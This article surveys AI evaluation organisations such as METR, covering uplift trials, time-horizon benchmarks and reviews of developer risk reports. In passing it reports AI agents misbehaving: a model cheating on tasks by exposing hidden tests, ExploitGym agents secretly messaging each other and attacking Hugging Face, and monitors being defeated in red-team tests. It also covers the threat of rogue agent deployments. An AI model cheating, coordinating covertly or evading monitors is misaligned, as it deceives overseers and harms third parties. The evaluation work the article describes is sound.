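# Dedicated organisations for running AI evaluation studies

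## What evaluation studies are and who runs them

An evaluation study is a planned investigation of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects its users. Researchers run one to answer a stated question, such as whether a chatbot lets an untrained person do laboratory work or whether a company's monitoring software would catch a misbehaving AI agent. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use the answers when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Governments and the public need the answers because they would otherwise have to rely on the developer's own claims.

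An evaluation organisation is one whose main work is running such studies on AI systems it did not build. These organisations are young. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is among the older ones, and it took that name only in December 2023.

### The main kinds of study

The simplest study is a benchmark run. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so researchers can compare different models' results. ExploitGym is a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as answer questions) has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents'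 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could have exploited the target through the specified vulnerability. The final score does not distinguish failures on these tasks from failures that reflect the agent's ability.

METR uses a different measure for tasks that would take a skilled engineer hours or days. It estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. In June, METR (2026) published an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as part of a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its developer releases it. The estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, when METR counted every attempt in which the model cheated as a failure. The model cheated often. In one case, it included code in an interim submission that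 exposed the task's hidden tests. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, while excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The choice of one scoring rule therefore changed the result more than twentyfold, and METR called none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied on one task on which the model did strikingly well, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with a researcher.

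In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers study a safeguard by attacking it. According to METR's *Updates* for October 2026, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misaligned behaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. Such tests can show that a safeguard has vulnerabilities, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is secure, because a better attacker may later find some.

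A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, by comparing them with people who lack it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) include in the term both randomised controlled trials (RCTs) and similar methods. An RCT assigns participants to groups by chance, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, use "human uplift study" more narrowly, as another name for an RCT.

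One such study is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Novices worked through biology questions and coding problems on a computer, some with large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) and some with ordinary internet access only. Accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them. The paper reports this as "4.16×" more accurate, which appears to be a ratio of odds and is therefore larger than the ratio of the two percentages. The gap was wider on a test of practical virology knowledge, at 27.7% with LLMs against 5.1% without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the Active Site trial, which tested novices on physical laboratory work and found no significant difference. In that trial, 4 of 77 participants with an LLM completed the core laboratory sequence, against 5 of 76 without.

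Some studies involve no new experiments. A risk report is a developer's assessment of the dangers of its models and of its safeguards, and an outside reviewer can read it much as a referee reads a journal submission. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report which argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. The argument relied on a staff survey, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of evidence that had come out since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Such a review judges both the risk and the reasoning, and the two judgements can differ. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"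 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, again accepted that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong, as it did in OpenAI's ExploitGym run. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software repository, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating seven questions. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. On motive, they mainly found that OpenAI's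 agents seemed to be trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Their scope did not include how OpenAI had run its own investigation or what it planned to fix.

### Who evaluates, and what "independent" means

Writers on AI classify evaluations by the assessor's relation to the product, using terms borrowed from product testing and auditing. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym. Much of the testing of frontier models is first-party. In a second-party evaluation, the assessor has a stake as a buyer or user, such as a hospital that tries out a diagnostic model before signing a contract. In a third-party evaluation, the assessor neither built the system nor means to buy it. People use these terms loosely, and some call a contractor hired by the developer a second party.

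In second-party evaluation, the buyer has the advantage of knowing the setting in which the system will work, but companies that deploy other firms' AI rarely get the developer information that such testing needs, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. As they describe it, third-party evaluation typically happens either because a frontier developer agrees to it or because the developer commissions and pays for it, and in both cases the developer controls the terms. Knowing that an evaluator is a third party is therefore not enough to judge how free it is, which requires separate questions about money, staff and publication.

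Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations, takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and the Hugging Face investigation alone used roughly $400,000 worth. It also receives some government money, from the AI Security Institute and from a contract with the European AI Office. An evaluator can therefore be independent of AI companies and still have to consider the interests of other funders.

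Staff ties are harder to count. They include shares, a past job at the developer, friends who still work there and the hope of a job later. People move between developers and evaluators so often that a rule against all such ties would exclude many people who know the work. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to be a researcher at OpenAI. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Even an unpaid evaluator can depend on being invited back, and no such policy removes that pressure. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies. They add that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders back affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

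Control over publication varies from one engagement to the next, even between the same two organisations. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review and to redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later. By then Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access close to an employee's, an arrangement called embedded evaluation. METR could freely state its top-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers were therefore less able to check the findings than with the first review, although the evaluators were better informed.

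### Research operations

Research operations is the practical work of running a study, and much of it is done by people other than the scientist who designed it. In an uplift trial, a coordinator takes the protocol through ethics review and answers the committee's questions. A recruiter advertises, screens applicants and chases participants who stop turning up. A site manager finds the laboratory, orders equipment and materials and keeps the safety records. Somebody also has to draw up the timetable and pay people. A data manager stores the results so that the analysts can tell which group each participant was in without learning any names.

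Testing an AI model requires support staff as well as scientists, even though it needs no laboratory. Engineers keep the test machines running. A coordinator hires human experts to do the same tasks while being timed, because calculating a model's time horizon requires human completion times. A lawyer negotiates the confidentiality agreement, a security lead controls access to the unreleased model, and a project manager spends much of the week obtaining missing documents from the developer. On a small study, one person, possibly the scientist, may do several of these jobs.

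GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, has published one insider's view of how much this work limits the field, based on one trial. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* names talent, "especially excellent ops", as the main barrier to more trials, ahead of cost, and recommends pooling efforts to build dedicated teams. Staff lists give only a rough idea of what share of people do this work. METR lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, but the operations staff presumably run the office as well as the studies.

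### Dedicated organisations and other hosts

A dedicated organisation keeps such people together from one study to the next, because its main business is studying other people's AI systems. Plenty of evaluation goes on elsewhere. A developer's own safety team has the fullest access, but it tests what its employer built. A nonprofit such as METR raises money from donors and can choose its own questions, as far as its access allows. A state institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, works inside government. A company sells evaluation as a service, and the consulting firm Accenture has recently set up such a practice with Anthropic. A university group fits studies in around teaching and other research, often with partners. Paskov and colleagues, for example, are spread over six universities and RAND, a policy research institute.

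### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, researcher Paul Christiano's AI safety nonprofit. Barnes had left OpenAI to start the team. Its best-known early work was examining GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The team had access only to early versions of the model and could not fine-tune it, that is, train it further on chosen examples to see what abilities emerged. The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave the Alignment Research Center, and on 4 December 2023 that it was becoming an independent nonprofit named METR.

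By then some people thought METR was an auditor. On 30 May 2024 Barnes wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and that nobody should describe the work that way. The work had been an informal pilot under a confidentiality agreement. METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release, and METR's access was too limited for a proper evaluation. METR's first aim was to develop the science of evaluation, with protocols that a government, a company's own team or another outside body could use.

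METR's access has grown a great deal since then, but the disclaimer has changed less than one might expect. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* still lists piloting third-party arrangements as one purpose of METR's model evaluations. In a footnote to the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR warned readers not to treat it as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

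Better contracts would deal with that objection, but not with one that Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, raised in a personal capacity in September 2026. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can support, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Auditors therefore do not yet have a standard to audit against for the risk that most concerns METR.

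## What it takes to run a study with human participants

Much of the work in a human uplift study comes before the first participant arrives, and mistakes made then are hard to repair later. The Active Site trial is a good example to follow from start to finish because the researchers reported what they had to change along the way. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Some had LLMs as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* sets out the method and results. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's two senior authors, described the labour and money the trial required in the same METR essay in which he named operations talent as the main barrier to more trials.

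### From a question to a task

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. To study that, researchers need a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. Active Site's narrow threat model concerned a novice who already has a working laboratory and the right materials, and who learns without a teacher. The trial did not test buying materials or setting up a laboratory, though these steps might well stop a real attacker.

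The trial used five tasks to represent reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to pipette accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus and measure a sample of RNA. Finishing the middle three was the primary outcome, the result the researchers had agreed in advance to judge the trial by. For safety, Active Site used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried one product through the whole procedure. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions. They chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, so operations staff also had to be ready for requests for the wrong materials.

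A pilot is a small rehearsal of the study, and when it is done poorly, researchers end up changing the rules after the study has started. Active Site made several such changes. On the second day it relaxed the pipetting standard for moving on to later tasks, because few participants could meet it. It cut the amount of DNA required for the cloning task from five micrograms to one, to match what the purification kits could hold. After the sessions had ended, but before the researchers knew who had been in which group, it lowered the threshold for virus production fivefold, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one. These changes look reasonable, but the last two had more to do with supplies than with science, and a full rehearsal with the real kits might have caught the problems.

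The pilots also made the work look easier than it was, which was more damaging. Pilot results suggested that 58.5% of novices without AI would manage the cloning task, but about 18% did in the trial. Active Site used the pilot figures to choose its sample size, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish all three core tasks.

### Approval and recruitment

An institutional review board, which protects people who take part in research, approved Active Site's protocol and every amendment. Active Site also had a biosafety committee and an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. Operations staff write the consent forms and submit each change for approval. If they do this badly, the study starts late while the laboratory stands empty, or it collects data under unapproved rules.

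The advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body that frontier developers set up), each had a representative on it. According to the Active Site paper, funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct. A commissioner who cares about independence might still want to keep funders off the board that authorises publication.

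Active Site recruited around Boston, at universities and community events, on social media and through recruitment platforms. It aimed for 160 people and enrolled 153. Participants could have no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and they had to be free for 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week, which few working adults could manage. Undergraduates made up 81% of the group, and half of the participants came from biological fields, so "novice" here means someone new to lab work, though often not to biology.

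Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. They attended 37 sessions on average, and 128 of them, 64 in each group, met the attendance standard of at least 35. If nobody follows up on absences, people drop out, which harms the comparison most when one group loses more people than the other.

### Assignment, training and supervision

In Active Site's study, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers from a public source, drawn at times registered beforehand, so an outsider can check that nobody repeated the draw to get a preferred result. The assignments went straight into a database that hid them from the study staff. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and each had a morning and an afternoon session. The statistician randomised within each session to keep the rooms from overfilling. Faulty randomisation may leave the groups different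 before the study begins, so Active Site compared them on age, education, biology experience and attitudes to LLMs, and found them well matched.

Before assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course in using LLMs, which may not have been enough. Some people in the LLM group hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text in which developers count usage). In the same group, 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. As Righetti points out, a trial like this measures the combined effect of a model's ability and the participants' skill in using it, so it can underestimate what more practised people would achieve. But the people who used LLMs most did no better at the cell culture task than those who used them less.

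Supervision mostly meant keeping the internet group away from AI, and both groups away from human help. Staff handed out laptops and phones with messaging and email blocked. For the internet group, they also blocked every known LLM tool, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post, and they could not study at home. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

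Other studies rely more on trust. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the researchers could not rule out that participants had used LLMs outside the study platform. They argued that most of the people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results. That is fair, but such people also have less reason to try as hard as a motivated attacker would.

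Whoever runs the study also has to manage the AI models. Active Site's participants used models without the developers' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, and presumably somebody had to arrange this with all three companies. During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the LLM group received both. The trial therefore tested access to the newest models that summer and cannot give a result for any one model.

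### Scoring and analysis

Scorers who know which group a sample came from may unintentionally judge it differently, and the data will not show that this happened. Participants knew whether they had an LLM, but Active Site hid the group assignments from everyone else except two coordinators, who collected the samples and took no part in design, scoring or analysis. Participants labelled their samples with a secret code and used invented names such as "Wise Wolf" in the laboratory. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing so that arrival time would not reveal which group a sample came from.

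The researchers registered their statistical plan before they learned the group assignments. Too few people had completed the core tasks for the test they had first chosen, so in the plan they replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts. The completion rates were 5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% without.

The group sizes allow a rough estimate of the smallest effect that the trial could have detected. For two groups of $n$ people each, the usual approximation is

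$$p_2 - p_1 = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ is the true success rate without LLMs and $p_2$ the rate with them. Active Site used a one-sided test at the 5% level, which makes $z_\alpha$ 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With 76 people in a group and 6.6% succeeding without LLMs, $p_2$ comes to about 20%. LLMs would have had to triple the completion rate before the trial could be relied on to notice. Given five successes in the internet group, the LLM group needed 13 to pass the test, and it had four. The researchers' own calculation is similar: the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, and only 36% for a doubling.

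The trial was therefore much weaker than planned, but it still provided some evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. It seems unlikely that mid-2025 models had a large absolute effect on the rate of completing all three tasks, but they could still have doubled that rate.

The LLMs most likely helped a little, and there were signs of this at individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who met the attendance standard, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but the researchers ran several such comparisons without correcting for their number. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group was ahead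 at 21 of them. This count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed a model that pooled the tasks. It estimated that the LLM group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Publication, cost and staff time

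In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had forecast the result. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, and both forecasts were too high. Righetti values forecasts registered in advance because they show what the result changed. Several people lowered their estimates of current risk. Without the forecasts, people could easily have said afterwards that everyone had expected LLMs to make little difference.

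The last session was on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By then the models were out of date, which is normal for this kind of work. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week trial. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the faster benchmarks. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, which is impossible once the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download.

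The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took the full attention of four people for over a year. Righetti estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. This comparison makes trials look somewhat better value than they are, since researchers can rerun a benchmark on the next model for very little. Righetti replies that most benchmarks now become too easy for models within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and giving participants another model to use adds little, but comparing two models with each other requires another group of participants.

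Designing and piloting tasks, getting approval and recruiting took much of the year. Drug companies can hire contract research organisations for this work. Active Site had to work most of it out for itself, and Righetti thinks the next trial could go faster now that it has.

### When participants will not work without AI

METR's trial of software developers was much smaller. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks that needed doing in software projects they knew well, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences between developers mattered less, and 16 people with 246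 tasks were enough to find an effect.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It trained them to use Cursor, an AI code editor that fewer than half of them had tried, and had them record their screens. Staff then labelled 143 hours of recordings, about 29% of the total, to see how the developers had spent their time. That share implies a total of about 490 hours of work, or about $74,000 in pay.

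Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. One weakness is that they reported their own working times. But they reported the time for each task separately and were wrong only about the overall pattern, so the trial still gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. It is poor evidence about AI today because it tested tools from early 2025.

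METR began a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why the design broke down in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers had come to expect so much of AI that more of them refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed," one said. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. The study was therefore missing many of the people and tasks for which AI would have made the most difference.

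Timing became unreliable as well. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, or turned to another job while an agent worked, and could not easily say how long any one task had taken. METR (2026) estimated a time saving of 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, with both confidence intervals including no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

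METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It attributes most of the refusals to higher expectations of AI, but accepts that lower pay probably contributed. Because the pay and the tools changed together, their effects can't be separated. Some selection also occurred in the first trial. One of its developers wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, about holding back tasks that felt too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI. The 2025 slowdown may therefore also be somewhat overstated.

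METR considered six other approaches, including shorter experiments, better pay, assigning each developer to one condition throughout, and giving everyone the same task. It has since piloted a version of the last approach. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed that reason to refuse, and participants could not choose the task. However, because the study compares only the two models, it does not measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

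### What practitioners say goes wrong

METR's difficulties were not unusual. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews held in July and August 2025 with 16 people, of 53 approached, who had run or were running human uplift studies. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two researchers independently sorted each transcript by theme. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants, and six of which concerned biology. Three of the studies will probably never be made public, for commercial or security reasons, which is a good reason to interview the people who ran them. But the sample was mostly American and included only one person from an AI company.

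The researchers were interested in validity, meaning whether a study supports the conclusion people draw from it. They found nine recurring problems and collected interviewees' suggestions for dealing with them.

| Problem | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some of the routes to an outcome | Shared libraries of tasks; scoring parts of a task as well as the whole |
| People already have AI in their everyday tools, so the right comparison group is unclear | Agreed conventions; a clear account of what the AI replaces |
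| The people of interest are unavailable or too expensive | Studying staggered product releases, where some customers get the AI first |
| Skill with AI varies and keeps rising | Testing for it, training participants, balancing the groups |
| The model changes during the study | Developers keep a version fixed and label it |
| The comparison group gets hold of AI, or participants swap tips | Blocked devices, separate schedules, an amnesty for people who admit it |
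| Participants know that they have AI, and their expectations affect their work | Hiding the groups from scorers and analysts, which helps only in part |
| Secrecy hides how the researchers did the study | Advisory boards; fuller reports for a restricted audience |
| Results do not carry over to later models or users | Common baselines; fixed versions; better documentation |

Of these, Paskov and colleagues regard only the changing model as unique to LLMs. One interviewee had seen the same model begin to refuse more requests after an unannounced update, and said that researchers who miss such a change end up "comparing apples and oranges". An operations team can detect changes by logging the version number and running a few standard questions every morning, but it needs the developer's cooperation to prevent them.

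Medical trials also have to keep the comparison group from getting the treatment, but this is harder in AI studies. A patient on a placebo usually cannot buy the experimental drug, whereas a participant assigned to work without AI can use a chatbot on their phone at home. Restrictions that prevent this also make the study less like ordinary life.

Another interviewee pointed out that, in a safety study, finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule it out on others. Active Site's result covers novices doing lab work but not, for example, a team of trained biologists designing something new. Studying such a team would be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

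The remedies are proposals from experienced people, and the interviews did not test them. Several need agreement across the whole field, which a single research team cannot bring about. Ten of the 16 interviewees had worked on only one uplift study. Much of this experience therefore belongs to people who may never run another, which is one argument for permanent teams.

### What stricter standards would ask of an operations team

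Kelly and colleagues wrote their 33 guidelines largely in answer to problems like these, drawing on standards from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. The guidelines cover whether the measurements capture the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, how far the result generalises, whether the statistics support it, and whether outsiders can check the work. Operations staff would do much of the work of following them, although most read as advice to scientists.

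The statistical standard alone would require larger studies. For a new claim about AI's effects, Kelly and colleagues want a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. If AI had no effect, a result that strong should turn up in fewer than one in 200 studies. Active Site planned for 75 people per group. It would have needed about 140 per group to have the same 90% probability of detecting the effect it expected, but with a two-sided test at the stricter level. It would have had to find about 130 more people who were free every weekday for eight weeks, and to accommodate them in a second laboratory or over a second summer.

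Other guidelines require more record-keeping. Researchers should register the protocol before they start, keep every version of it public, and document each departure when it happens. When the pipetting standard changed on the second day of Active Site's study, for example, somebody would have had to record the reason as well as tell 153 people. The team should also keep the model version the same throughout and monitor who uses AI. If participants are likely to share what they learn, the team should assign whole classes or teams to one condition, which usually requires more participants. It should recruit beyond students in rich Western countries, test participants' skill with AI, and enrol enough people at each skill level to compare the levels.

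The guidelines on openness have four levels. At the first, researchers disclose what they did, and at the second they share the data, code and materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that everything is there and that the code runs. At the fourth, others repeat the analysis, try different methods on the same data, or run the study again with new participants. Researchers have to plan for this early, because if the consent form does not let them share each participant's anonymised data, it is usually too late to ask once participants have left.

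Active Site would do well on many of the guidelines, since it registered its plans and published its code. It would fall short on others because it let the models change, used a one-sided test at 5% and recruited from one city. Kelly and colleagues accept that smaller teams may struggle to follow the guidelines, and nobody has yet tested whether studies that do so turn out better.

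## What it takes to test models and review developers' safety claims

An experienced team can test an AI model in a couple of weeks, whereas the Active Site trial took over a year. The team can only work that fast if, by the time a developer offers access to a new model, somebody has written the tasks, confirmed that they have solutions, timed people doing them and set up the software that runs them.

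### Preparing the tasks

METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task has to be self-contained and clear enough for a computer to score the result. METR estimates how long most tasks take a person by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. METR thinks the results probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does such work every day. Leaving out failed attempts may lower the figures, since the people who give up are probably slower.

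METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In its usual form, the probability that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The estimate of $h$ depends mostly on tasks of about that length, which the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If the model solves nearly everything, the data show that $h$ is large but not how large.

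The tasks need regular repair. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks METR removed or rewrote had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. After the revision, METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Comparing figures from the old and new suites can therefore be misleading.

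METR also replaced the software it had built in 2023 for running evaluations with Inspect, an open-source framework from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A new organisation can use Inspect too, which saves it one of the larger engineering jobs.

### Testing a model before release

When the model arrives, engineers connect it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work on a task. They also control who can use the model and debug any unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. They then work on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. A poor set-up can make a capable model look weak, and in a safety test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. METR's engineers therefore try the model on a small development set, choose among several scaffolds and fix failures unrelated to ability. They keep the main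 test set separate so that they do not tune the scaffold to it.

Evaluators depend on developers for some of what they need. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, and that training would not have encouraged the model to hide information. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final version and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

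METR then runs the model six times on each test task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task turns out to need fixing. Staff check that the model had a large enough token budget and look for cheating. LLMs, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. The checks for cheating are worth the time, because GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on them. METR believes the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

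METR (2026) ran a smaller test on Claude Mythos 5 in June, using only 38 of its hardest software tasks and hoping to set a quick upper bound on the model's ability. If a model fails the hardest tasks, evaluators can rule out the abilities those tasks require without running the rest. But Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR could not set the bound, and would need to develop more hard tasks to do so from testing alone.

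METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread nuanced instructions, and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. It also considered the general trend and a little information from Anthropic. The judgement seems reasonable, but it rests on researchers' interpretation of a few weaknesses, and no score directly supports it. In its published summary of about 300 words, METR acknowledges that a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations and information from the developer.

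Most tests of this kind depend on the developer's cooperation. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 involved the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator needs no permission to test such models, but it can't start until they are released. It must also find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the evaluator's private tasks.

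### Assessing several developers at once

A pre-deployment evaluation comes too late for some risks. As METR argued in January 2025, a model can be dangerous while only its developer's staff are using it. A review of the developer's risk report can cover that period, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's February and August reports appeared roughly two to three months after the reports.

In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published that May. The main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept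 it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR organised the work around what agents could do, what they might try to do and whether the companies would stop them. It studied ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also asked the companies how they used agents internally. To study motive, it collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests.

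The evidence on safeguards was less even. The companies described their monitoring systems to METR, but METR placed a researcher inside only one company, Anthropic. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, identifies him as David Rein in its video *Landmark new METR report*. Over three weeks, he found that he could defeat Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught him almost immediately if it had also been monitoring his notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do what he did. This is good evidence about Anthropic but much weaker evidence about the other three companies.

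A study like this also takes much legal and editorial work. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm, advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public one, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR made public, according to METR posts reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Holding confidential material from several companies makes an evaluator worth attacking, and in August METR disclosed two security incidents of its own.

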